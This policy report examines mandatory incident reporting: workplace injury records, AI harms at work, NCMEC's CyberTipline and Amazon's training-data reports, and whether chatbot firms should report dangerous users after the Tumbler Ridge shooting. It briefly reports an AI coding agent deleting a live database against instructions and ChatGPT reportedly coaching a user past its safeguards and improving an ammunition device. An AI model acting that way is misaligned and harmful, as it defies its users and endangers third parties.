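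Hodgson and Fagan, in *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses*, describe an OSHA programme that inspected employers' records from 2009 to 2012 and found violations in close to half of the facilities visited. They conclude that under-recording is more likely where the reported rate is lower. A regulator should therefore treat an unusually low rate in a dangerous industry as a reason to visit.

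Audits of employers' injury records need to happen soon after the injuries and include interviews with workers. GAO found that OSHA's routine audits took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of 753 audits, although interviews were the only evidence that didn't come from the employer.

The case for publishing injury data rests more on hope than on evidence. Employers report their own injuries and may respond to publicity by recording fewer. When OSHA adopted a rule in 2016 to put employers' data online, the Department of Labor compared it to publishing the results of restaurant hygiene inspections, but those results come from inspectors rather than from the restaurants.

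The 2016 rule also prohibited employers from discouraging workers from reporting, according to ISHN's *OSHA issues final rule to collect injury, illness data for online posting*. That addresses a real cause of underreporting, but its effect is uncertain. Eighteen of the 20 studies in Kyung and colleagues' review looked at only a single period. They can show that workers with unsupportive managers report less, but not that a legal protection would make them report more.

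### AI incidents at work

Few AI incidents at work are injuries, and some are much harder to notice than injuries. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing. According to the claim, one rejected applicant was offered an interview after applying again with a later date of birth, which most rejected applicants would never think to try.

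Bad advice can also go unnoticed. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for business owners told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. If a company's internal AI assistant made the same mistake, workers could lose money for months before anyone checked.

Leaks and damaging actions by AI agents are easier to recognise, but the person who knows about them may be the one at fault. Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots in 2023 after engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Lemkin complained publicly, but an employee who had given an agent too much access might keep quiet.

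Most physical injuries so far have involved machines rather than chatbots. In November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea, reportedly because it failed to distinguish him from a box.

If an employee types threats against a supervisor into the office AI assistant, the employer may have to make a risk report. As with school alerts, someone should first read the messages in context. A wider duty to report worrying messages would discourage employees from asking the assistant about depression or debt.

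### What employers must report now

Colorado came closest to imposing a general reporting duty on employers. Its 2024 AI act would have required them to tell the attorney general about discrimination by a high-risk system and to assess such systems every year. The assessments were needed because an employer that must report only the discrimination it discovers has a good reason not to look for any.

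The duty never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The US Department of Justice then moved to join the case, and the state attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists both the yearly assessments and the reports to the attorney general among the requirements legislators removed.

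The new act focuses on telling people about important automated decisions. Employers must also keep records for at least three years after a decision, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The attorney general may be able to find discrimination in these records, but employers no longer have to report it.

Newer American proposals mostly concern jobs. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI was involved in the layoffs they announce. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require yearly reports on how AI affects hiring, layoffs and working hours. The governor had not yet signed it in July, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan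 Bill* (2025) describes a similar proposal in Congress.

Another federal bill does cover serious AI incidents, but it puts the duty on developers (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). None of these measures would make an employer tell a regulator that an AI system had harmed someone. The EU's duty on deployers will cover some recruitment and management software, but not before December 2027.

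If an AI-controlled robot puts a worker in hospital, the employer must already report it to OSHA, though the form has no specific question about AI. Adding one would be the simplest reform, but even small changes to OSHA's forms can take years. OSHA proposed a column for muscle and joint disorders in 2010 and dropped the proposal in 2025 in its *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements*.

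### Employer reports, worker reports or logs

A reporting duty on employers works best for harm that is serious and easy to define, such as a death or a hospital admission. The Massachusetts figures show that employers will miss or hide many cases even then. The duty is still worth having because the employer controls the system and can correct it, but the regulator should ask for proof of the correction. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimated that in 87 per cent of the investigations OSHA left to employers, OSHA either hadn't justified that decision or had closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard was gone.

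A protected reporting channel for workers would reveal incidents that managers prefer to ignore. It should also be open to contractors and job applicants, and the law should forbid employers from punishing anyone who uses it in good faith. That protection needs to cover people who report their own honest mistakes, as aviation's confidential system does. An engineer who expects to lose her job for pasting code into a chatbot won't report it. Still, people can report only what they see, and a single rejected applicant can't see that a system is rejecting everyone over 55.

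Automatic logs can reveal that pattern. A record of each applicant's age and result would have exposed iTutorGroup's alleged rule even if nobody had complained. But logs show what a system did, not who was hurt, so inspectors need complaints to know where to look. Logs of staff conversations would also let managers read what workers had asked about illness or trade unions. Employers should routinely log decisions and agents' actions, but save a conversation only when someone reports a problem with it.

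Inspectors must also check the logs before the deadline for penalties passes. According to GAO, a 2012 court decision effectively limited how long OSHA has to penalise recording failures, so an audit two years after a failure may find a violation that OSHA can no longer penalise. A law on AI logs should allow more time for penalties.

The three methods work best together, with different duties for different incidents.

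| AI incident | What the employer should have to do |
|---|---|
| Death or hospital admission | Report it within the existing deadline and say how AI was involved |
| Discrimination in hiring, pay or appraisal | Report it to the authority that enforces discrimination law, and review the decisions |
| Agent's action that seriously harms people outside the company | Report it to the regulator for that industry |
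| Leak of personal data | Follow existing privacy law |
| Leak of the company's own secrets, or bad advice that caused no serious harm | Record it |

### Employers' objections

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that Colorado has published no estimate of what its new rules will cost businesses. It wants businesses to have at least a year to comply, or a staged start, and a chance to correct mistakes before any penalty. The rules don't require incident reports, but employers would probably make the same arguments about a duty to report incidents.

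Publishing an estimate and phasing in the duty are reasonable requests. Letting employers correct mistakes makes sense when a form is incomplete, but not when they hid an injury. The cost should also be modest if employers report only serious harm and small firms don't have to keep logs. Small firms should still report deaths and severe injuries, as they must under OSHA's rules.

**Trade secrets.** A regulator needs few of the details about AI use that a company may fear revealing to competitors, and it can keep the report confidential. When OSHA proposed in 2013 to collect injury records electronically, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the real purpose was to publish them. A legislature can avoid that dispute by requiring reports but publishing only totals, at least until someone shows that naming employers improves safety more than it discourages reporting.

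**Liability.** An employer that reports discrimination may be giving evidence to the people it rejected. Lawmakers could keep the report itself out of court, as they did for hospitals' device reports. In discrimination cases, Colorado's new act divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their responsibility, so an employer with good logs may be able to show that the software company was to blame. An employer whose own settings caused the discrimination doesn't have this incentive to keep logs, so the law has to require them.

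## What has the duty to report child abuse images shown about online platforms?

Platforms report child abuse images in very large numbers, and some of their reports lead the police to children in danger. Many others are useless, partly because American law punishes a company for failing to report but not for sending a report with too little information to act on. In 2025 Amazon alone sent more than a million reports that investigators could not use.

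### A duty to report but not to search

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American non-profit funded mostly by the federal government. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. Its staff try to work out where the offender and the victim are, then pass the report to the police there.

A platform that gains "actual knowledge" of child sexual abuse material (sexual images or videos of children) must report it as soon as reasonably possible. The threshold is lower for teachers, who must report on reasonable suspicion. The law expressly does not require platforms to look for the material, monitor their users or scan their files.

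The reason is the Fourth Amendment, which generally stops the government from searching private files without a warrant. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that a platform forced by law to search would be acting for the government, and courts could throw out whatever it found. A duty to search could therefore make offenders harder to convict.

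Many platforms scan anyway because they don't want the material on their services, but their efforts vary widely. In 2023 Facebook sent 17.8 million reports, Apple sent 267 and the messaging service Telegram sent none. A company may send few reports only because it isn't looking for the material.

Congress strengthened the duty in May 2024 with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act).

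| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| What platforms must report | Mainly child sexual abuse material | Also child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children |
| Maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure | $150,000 | $850,000, or $600,000 for platforms with fewer than 100 million monthly users |
| Maximum fine for later failures | $300,000 | $1 million, or $850,000 for the smaller platforms |
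| How long platforms must keep what they reported | 90 days | 1 year |

Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC credits the act that widened the reporting duty, and calls the new figure a more realistic reflection of how many children traffickers exploit online. The wider duty probably explains much of the rise, but the same act also raised the fines, and it is impossible to say how much of the increase they caused. These are also reports, not confirmed victims. NCMEC doesn't say how many the police confirmed, so nobody can calculate how many more confirmed cases the extra reports produced.

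### How many reports are usable

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. All but about 170,000 came from companies, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of those. The total had fallen from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began letting platforms bundle reports of the same viral image, as the campaign group Fight the New Drug notes. The yearly total is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse there is.

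More than 10 per cent of the companies' reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information to show where the offence took place, so NCMEC couldn't send them to a particular police force. The share of useless reports is at least that high, because a report can include a location and still not help an investigation.

NCMEC also divides reports into "referrals", which usually give the police enough to act on, and "informational" reports, which either lack detail or contain images that many people have already reported. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the total, which NCMEC doesn't explain, but roughly a fifth of reports were informational, down from about half in 2022. Some of that drop may come from bundling, which removes many duplicates from the count.

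NCMEC publicly names companies whose reports are especially poor. Its list for 2025 has twelve companies that each sent at least 100 reports, with more than half of those reports lacking an adequate location. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Elon Musk's xAI, the image-generation company Invoke AI, and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. The list also includes Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools.

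### Amazon's million reports

Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's checks on its own training data, so most of that year's increase is not evidence of a rise in AI-made abuse images.

*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by The Star, describes how Amazon screens the data it collects from outside sources, including the public web, to train its AI models. Before training, software computes a code called a hash for each file and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Amazon removed the files that matched and reported them. It had deliberately set the software to accept loose matches, which its spokesperson said "yields a high percentage of false positives". According to Amazon, none of the reported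 material was AI-generated.

Investigators couldn't use these reports because Amazon didn't say where the files came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," said Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers behind the 2024 study, that the reports included neither the file nor its hash. She published the reply with her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

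Amazon says it didn't have the information for a usable report. It also says it warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. This is a partial defence, since a file in a training set has no user account attached. But it doesn't explain the missing hashes, because the software needed a hash to find each match.

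These reports were more like failure reports than risk reports. They described contaminated data rather than a particular person, but Amazon sent them to a system built to locate people. The most useful detail would often have been the image's web address, so that NCMEC could ask the host to remove it.

**The reporting form made the confusion worse.** It has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different things, including an AI-made image, a user's request for one, or a photograph of a real child in training data. In July 2025 The New York Times described 485,000 AI-related reports from a six-month period as a flood of AI-made images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports. The press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim, which went uncorrected until Bloomberg's article in January 2026. A regulator that collects AI incident reports could avoid this by asking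 separately what the AI system did.

The AI figures are hard to interpret even without Amazon's reports. The current version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* excludes those reports and breaks down the remaining 400,000 or so.

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user putting an abuse file into an AI tool, or altering one, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
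| A user uploading a file and typing prompts to try to generate abuse images | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | More than 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | More than 3,000 |
| Unclear how AI was involved | More than 200,000 |

In about half of the cases, then, NCMEC can't tell what part AI played. Companies also rarely label AI-made images as such. They flagged about 11,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified 158,000. Some platforms may not have recognised the images as artificial, especially if users had made them elsewhere.

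Other AI companies also report. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier, according to TechStory. OpenAI and Google both told Bloomberg that they had found and reported suspected abuse material in training data. Anthropic said it had scanned its data but had not reported any such material from it, and Meta wouldn't say whether it had found any. McNulty said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon contained enough detail to pass on to the police. That seems to conflict with the 200,000 unclear reports and with the inclusion of three other AI companies on NCMEC's list, but it suggests that a company can scan training data without sending a million reports that lack such detail.

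NCMEC says that reports from Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr improved significantly in early 2026 and that more of them now lead to police referrals or requests to remove images. No fine forced these companies to improve. Bad publicity may have helped, but NCMEC had also raised the problem with Amazon privately.

Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. NCMEC still criticised Amazon publicly, but a body that receives AI incident reports would be in a stronger position if it didn't need money from the companies that report to it.

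### Why police can't tell which reports matter

The Stanford study described many of these problems two years before the Amazon story. Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including platform employees, police officers, NCMEC staff, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Only about a quarter of the people they approached agreed to take part. The platforms that took part were already making some effort to find abuse material, so the study may make companies look better than they are.

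The police had too many reports, with some detectives responsible for 2,000 a year. But the researchers concluded that the bigger problem was telling the reports apart. Two reports might each describe a user who uploaded one illegal image, and nothing in them would show that one investigation would lead nowhere while the other would uncover a man abusing a child. A tip about a single image once led to the arrest of five people, including a father who was selling his son for abuse.

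Companies made reports harder to sort by leaving fields on the form blank or filling them in badly. One platform at first gave the IP address from which a user had logged in, when the police needed the one used for the upload. The form also has a box for memes, because people share some illegal images as jokes or in outrage. If the company doesn't tick it, an officer may get a search warrant before discovering that the image is one he has seen many times.

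Some companies also withheld their own suspicions. An officer described reports that listed several password changes, and he guessed that someone had hacked the account. The platform never said so, and he felt obliged to investigate the owner. Platform employees told the researchers that a wrong guess could damage a prosecution or expose the company to blame. Other platforms dealt with this risk by offering their interpretation and asking the police to verify it.

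**Platforms also have good reason to over-report.** Suppose a moderator sees an explicit picture of someone who could be 17 or 22. An honest mistake about age shouldn't lead to a fine, because the law punishes only knowing and wilful failures to report. But no authority will confirm in advance that the picture is legal, and an unnecessary report has almost no downside for the company. An employee of a platform new to reporting told researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," and then asked them whether that was right.

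Banks respond to fines for unreported money laundering in much the same way. Individual reporters vary more, and a teacher who reports too readily may work beside one who reports too little. But a platform's software applies the same setting to every file, so one cautious decision can affect a whole country's statistics, as Amazon's did.

**Investigations are also delayed when no human has opened the reported file.** In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC was a government body or agent, so the Fourth Amendment limits what it can open. In 2021 another appeals court ruled that investigators need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the company had looked at it, even if its hash matches a known abuse image. Two other appeals courts had ruled that a match was enough to open the file without a warrant. NCMEC now leaves such files closed unless they were publicly available,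 and many police forces get a warrant to be safe.

In 2023, NCMEC sent American task forces about 592,000 usable reports with files attached. In 40 per cent of those reports, the company hadn't marked any of the files as viewed or publicly available, so officers had to apply for a warrant before they could see which cases were worst. The researchers heard of no judge refusing one.

Having staff open every file would avoid much of this delay, and two of the platforms in the study reviewed all their reports. Others sent some reports automatically because they didn't have enough moderators or wanted to spare them from looking at known abuse images again. The police are then the first people to check those files.

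### Children found through the CyberTipline

Most people in the Stanford study thought the system valuable despite its faults, and there is evidence that it helps find abused children. NCMEC says that investigators identified more than 275 victims of AI-made abuse images in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. NCMEC also marked more than 53,000 reports in 2025, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

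Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5 to 7.6 per cent. A task force officer estimated that 3.8 per cent of reports in his state in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child who was being blackmailed with sexual images. At that rate, about 34,500 of the 908,762 reports that task forces received in 2023 would have helped a child. This is a rough guess based on one officer's estimate, and several reports may concern the same child, but it shows how a reporting system can do a lot of good even if only a small share of reports lead to help.

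Arrest counts also miss some of the benefit, because they don't include the removal of images. NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about abusive or exploitative content in 2025, and platforms removed the average image or video in 2.6 days. Removal matters to a victim whose pictures have circulated for years, even if the police never find the person who posted them.

None of this shows how many children the legal duty itself has helped. Platforms search voluntarily, and some would presumably report without a law, as foreign companies already do. Of the companies registered with the CyberTipline, 23 per cent are based outside the United States. But the duty does stop an American company from finding abuse material and deleting it without reporting it.

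### What has improved

*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes how several of the study's recommendations were soon adopted. The REPORT Act lengthened the time platforms must store evidence, which they had often deleted by the time an officer asked for it. The Act also gave legal protection to contractors that store material for NCMEC, which had struggled to find a cloud company willing to take the risk.

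The Tech Coalition, an industry group, published a free guide to reporting in July 2024. Small platforms needed one because NCMEC had avoided giving written advice, fearing that courts would see the platforms as following government orders. The act allowed NCMEC to issue guidelines on signs of trafficking and enticement, which it did the same year.

The form itself will take longer to fix. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was at an early stage of a multi-year overhaul that would allow more detailed reports. Even with a better form, the detail in a report will depend on what companies choose to enter, because the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* still leaves the contents to "the sole discretion of the provider". A company can be fined up to $1 million for knowingly failing to report, but it faces no fine for submitting a report that contains almost no information.

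Congress could require companies to include a few basic facts in their reports whenever they already have them, such as the time of the upload, the IP address it came from and whether a person has viewed the file. Such a rule wouldn't require companies to search for material, so it should raise fewer constitutional problems than a duty to scan.

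## Should AI platforms have to report users who may be dangerous?

A platform should have to report a user only once a trained person has read the conversation and found a credible threat of serious violence. If platforms had to report everyone their software flagged, they could easily report a thousand harmless people to the police for every dangerous one. Nobody has tested even the narrow duty, and it could backfire by giving companies a reason to stop looking for threats.

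### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff discussed what to do and banned the account but didn't call the police. According to the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the company's standard for calling them was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it concluded that her activity didn't meet it.

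Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

The staff may have applied their standard correctly, since the killings came about eight months after the ban and perhaps no attack was imminent in June. But a standard that requires imminence excludes the cases in which the authorities would have the most time to act. A teacher who suspects that a parent is beating a child doesn't have to show that another beating is imminent before reporting it.

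The ban also did little to make anyone safer. It closed one account, and the company then seems to have lost track of someone it had found alarming enough to ban.

Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. Robert Diab, who teaches law in British Columbia, points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and the lawful owner, another person, petitioned to get them back. Diab takes this as a sign that the mental-health system failed more than AI regulation did.

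The same facts can support a duty to report. The police knew about the guns and the crises, and OpenAI knew what she had typed. A report would have combined this information, which might have affected the decision about the guns. It might equally have been added to an already long file and changed nothing.

### What OpenAI promised, and the lawsuits

In early March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, obtained assurances from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Diab, the company would set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, work with privacy, mental-health and police experts on how it reviews "high-risk cases", and recheck past cases for any it should report. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) adds that the company has pledged to get better at detecting banned users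 who return.

These are sensible steps, and the last one addresses an obvious fault. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many users it has referred to the police since then, or what happened after those referrals. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether it now reports too little or too much.

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Staff and students from the school filed 30 more in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia sued the company later that month for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from mediation.

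OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits. It argues that British Columbia's courts should hear them because the central issues are local policing, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December the judge refused to keep the shooter's chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. The ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

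American law generally bars companies that carry people's electronic messages from disclosing them, except in emergencies. The judge found that OpenAI had failed to show that this law applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If other courts agree, chatbot companies will find it harder to argue that the law prevents them from reporting a threat before it becomes an emergency.

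The case also involves an alleged product failure. CP24 describes *Mother Jones* articles reporting that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. It also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested improvements. If this is accurate, OpenAI had both a user and a product failure to report, and a regulator would have needed to know about the failure even if she had never hurt anyone.

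### The argument from therapists

The usual legal model for a duty to report dangerous users is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told staff at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later killed her. In 1976 California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person.

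Lior counts 29 American states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that only allow it. Since 2013, California therapists have been able to satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

She thinks courts could extend the principle to AI companies. A company, like a therapist, may have special knowledge of a danger. It also owes its users less confidentiality than a therapist owes patients, so disclosure conflicts less with its role. And a claim based on a duty to protect would depend on what people at the company knew and did, which is easier for a court to examine than whether a language model is defective. She regards the OpenAI case as relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and people then read them.

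The point about confidentiality is weaker than it looks, because many users believe their chats are private even though the law may protect them poorly. Two such users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors read millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

**A therapist also knows far more about the person.** She can ask what a patient meant, check whether he owns a gun and see him again. A platform's reviewer usually has only a transcript and an email address. Lior herself doubts that moderators would have the expertise to predict violence.

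A therapist's relationship with a patient is closer than a platform's with a user, but a chatbot takes part in the conversation. If it encouraged a plan or helped the user improve a weapon, the company that runs it has a stronger reason to act than someone who only overheard the conversation.

Many chatbot cases also have no identifiable victim to warn. The nearest match to *Tarasoff* may be a lawsuit by a woman known as Jane Doe. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes her claim that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but warned none of the people named in his chats. By contrast, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For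 FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is harder to use when staff have read the conversations and discussed whether to contact the police.

When the person in danger is the user, as in the Gavalas case, the platform may have no obvious person to tell. Lior suggests letting adults name an emergency contact when they sign up. This avoids sending police to someone who is suicidal, though the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

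The history of *Tarasoff* should lower expectations of any such duty. Poddar's doctors alerted the campus police orally and in writing, but officers questioned him, thought him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. In a 2014 article comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Perhaps patients stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists avoided dangerous patients. States that adopted a duty may have differed in other ways too, so the estimate isn't proof, but it is a reason not to assume that requiring warnings saves lives.

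### What existing and proposed laws require

California and New York require operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers the user to a crisis service. Neither law requires the company to identify the user to anyone. From July 2027, operators in California must also send a state office a yearly count of these referrals, without personal details.

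The EU comes closer to a real reporting duty. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to promptly inform police or judicial authorities when they become aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Does it identify the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
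| California's companion-chatbot law | A user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | The user gets a crisis referral; a state office gets yearly totals | No |
| New York's companion-chatbot law | The same | The user gets a crisis referral | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Yes, if the company has the details |
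| OpenAI's own policy in June 2025 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Police | Yes |

The European threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used. If a similar user had lived in Germany, the staff who debated what to do might have had to report her. But the duty applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request, and it is debatable whether a chatbot fits that definition. The duty also concerns crimes, so it wouldn't normally cover a user who is a danger only to himself.

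There is little evidence on how the European duty works. The act requires platforms to publish data on the content they remove, but it doesn't appear to require figures on reports made under Article 18. There also seems to be no study of how many of those reports helped the police. This is a missed opportunity, because the duty has applied to all hosting services since February 2024.

Canada is considering Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission. The justice minister tabled a statement on the bill's implications for constitutional rights in October 2026. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill may affect. Any duty to give the police a user's private conversations would raise both issues, so it matters a great deal when platforms must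 report and to whom. A duty to report to a commission would intrude much less than a duty to report to the police, provided the commission didn't forward every report to them.

### How many harmless users would companies report?

Dangerous users are so rare that even accurate software mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 100 million users, of whom 100 are dangerous. If its software catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it flags 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then pass on 80 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones, they report 72 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones.

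| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Yield (share who are dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Reported after careful review | 72 | About 1,000 | 7% |
| Reported after defensive review | 81 | About 10,000 | 0.8% |

Without review, fewer than one in a thousand reports would concern a dangerous person. Careful review raises that share to about 7 per cent, but the reviewers also dismiss 18 dangerous people whom the software had flagged. The software misses another 10, so the reviewers never see them.

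The last row shows what might happen if the company faced a heavy fine for missing any dangerous user. Its reviewers pass on 90 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones. They report 9 more dangerous users and about 9,000 more harmless ones, so only about 0.1 per cent of the extra reports are correct, hardly better than the rate for the software's flags alone.

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the platform needs about nine full-time reviewers, which a company with 100 million users can easily afford. Reporting places a larger burden on the police and on users reported by mistake. If the police spend one working day on each report, they need about five full-time officers under careful review and about 46 under defensive review. Each mistaken report may also send officers to the home of someone harmless, such as a user writing a crime novel.

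Whether a yield of 7 per cent is good enough depends partly on what is being reported. The CyberTipline can be worthwhile even though only a small share of its reports lead to help for a child. But a report of an illegal image concerns something that exists, whereas a threat report is a prediction and may send armed police to a person in distress.

These figures may also be too optimistic. Reviewers might well forward 5 per cent of the false flags, because angry venting and real intent can look alike in a transcript. That would lower the yield to 1.4 per cent. No one could measure the yield directly, because if the police visit a man and he never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless all along or the visit may have stopped him. Police could more usefully record whether they found a weapon, a plan or an intended victim.

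### Objections, and how well they stand up

Diab mainly objects that AI companies lack the context to judge a threat. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child abuse images. He argues that those reporters detect a possible crime, whereas a chatbot company would have to interpret language and predict behaviour. People ask chatbots for help with violent fiction and games, and some are just venting anger. Professional threat assessment relies on a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, and a company has almost none of that information.

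This is a strong argument against reporting users only because software flagged them. It is less convincing when people have read a conversation and found it alarming enough to ban the user. Mandated reporters often lack context too, and they are legally required only to pass on a suspicion. The main difficulty is that platforms would have too many suspicions to pass on. A child protection agency can look into a teacher's two reports a year, but the police can't look into the background of every user who alarmed a moderator.

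**An independent triage body might help.** Diab discusses other commentators' suggestion that companies report to an independent commission of threat-assessment professionals, which would decide what the police need to see. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a national centre that filters them this way. Diab accepts that a commission could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable. But he thinks it wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because companies would still have to scan millions of conversations and the commission would still be reading fragments.

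Whether he is right about the fragments depends on what else the commission could see. If it could check police records, it would have learned of the guns and the mental-health calls in Tumbler Ridge within minutes. This access would make its decisions much better, but it would also create a government office that reads private conversations alongside people's police files, which many Canadians would reasonably find alarming. The commission should probably be able to ask the police specific questions about a person who has made a credible threat, without open access to police records or companies' chats.

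It would also add a step, and steps take time. When an attack seems imminent, the company should ring the police directly.

Another objection is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. Diab notes that many use them to work through difficult emotions. If they think a dark remark could bring the police, they may say nothing to anyone, even though talking would have helped some of them. Nobody has measured this effect. OpenAI already monitors conversations and can refer users to the police under its own policy. A narrow legal duty might therefore change behaviour less than the first such policy did, though a well-publicised mistake could change it much more.

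Geist worries more about where a reporting duty would lead. He distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may say from rules that make companies monitor what people say to it. He expects that once chatbot companies must report users, the same standard will apply to email, text messages and files in cloud storage, and so to nearly everything people write.

A legislature could prevent that by limiting the duty to chatbots, which are different because they take part in the conversation. But mandated reporting spread far beyond doctors and serious injuries, which supports Geist's view. A duty for AI platforms should therefore have an expiry date or a compulsory review before anyone can extend it.

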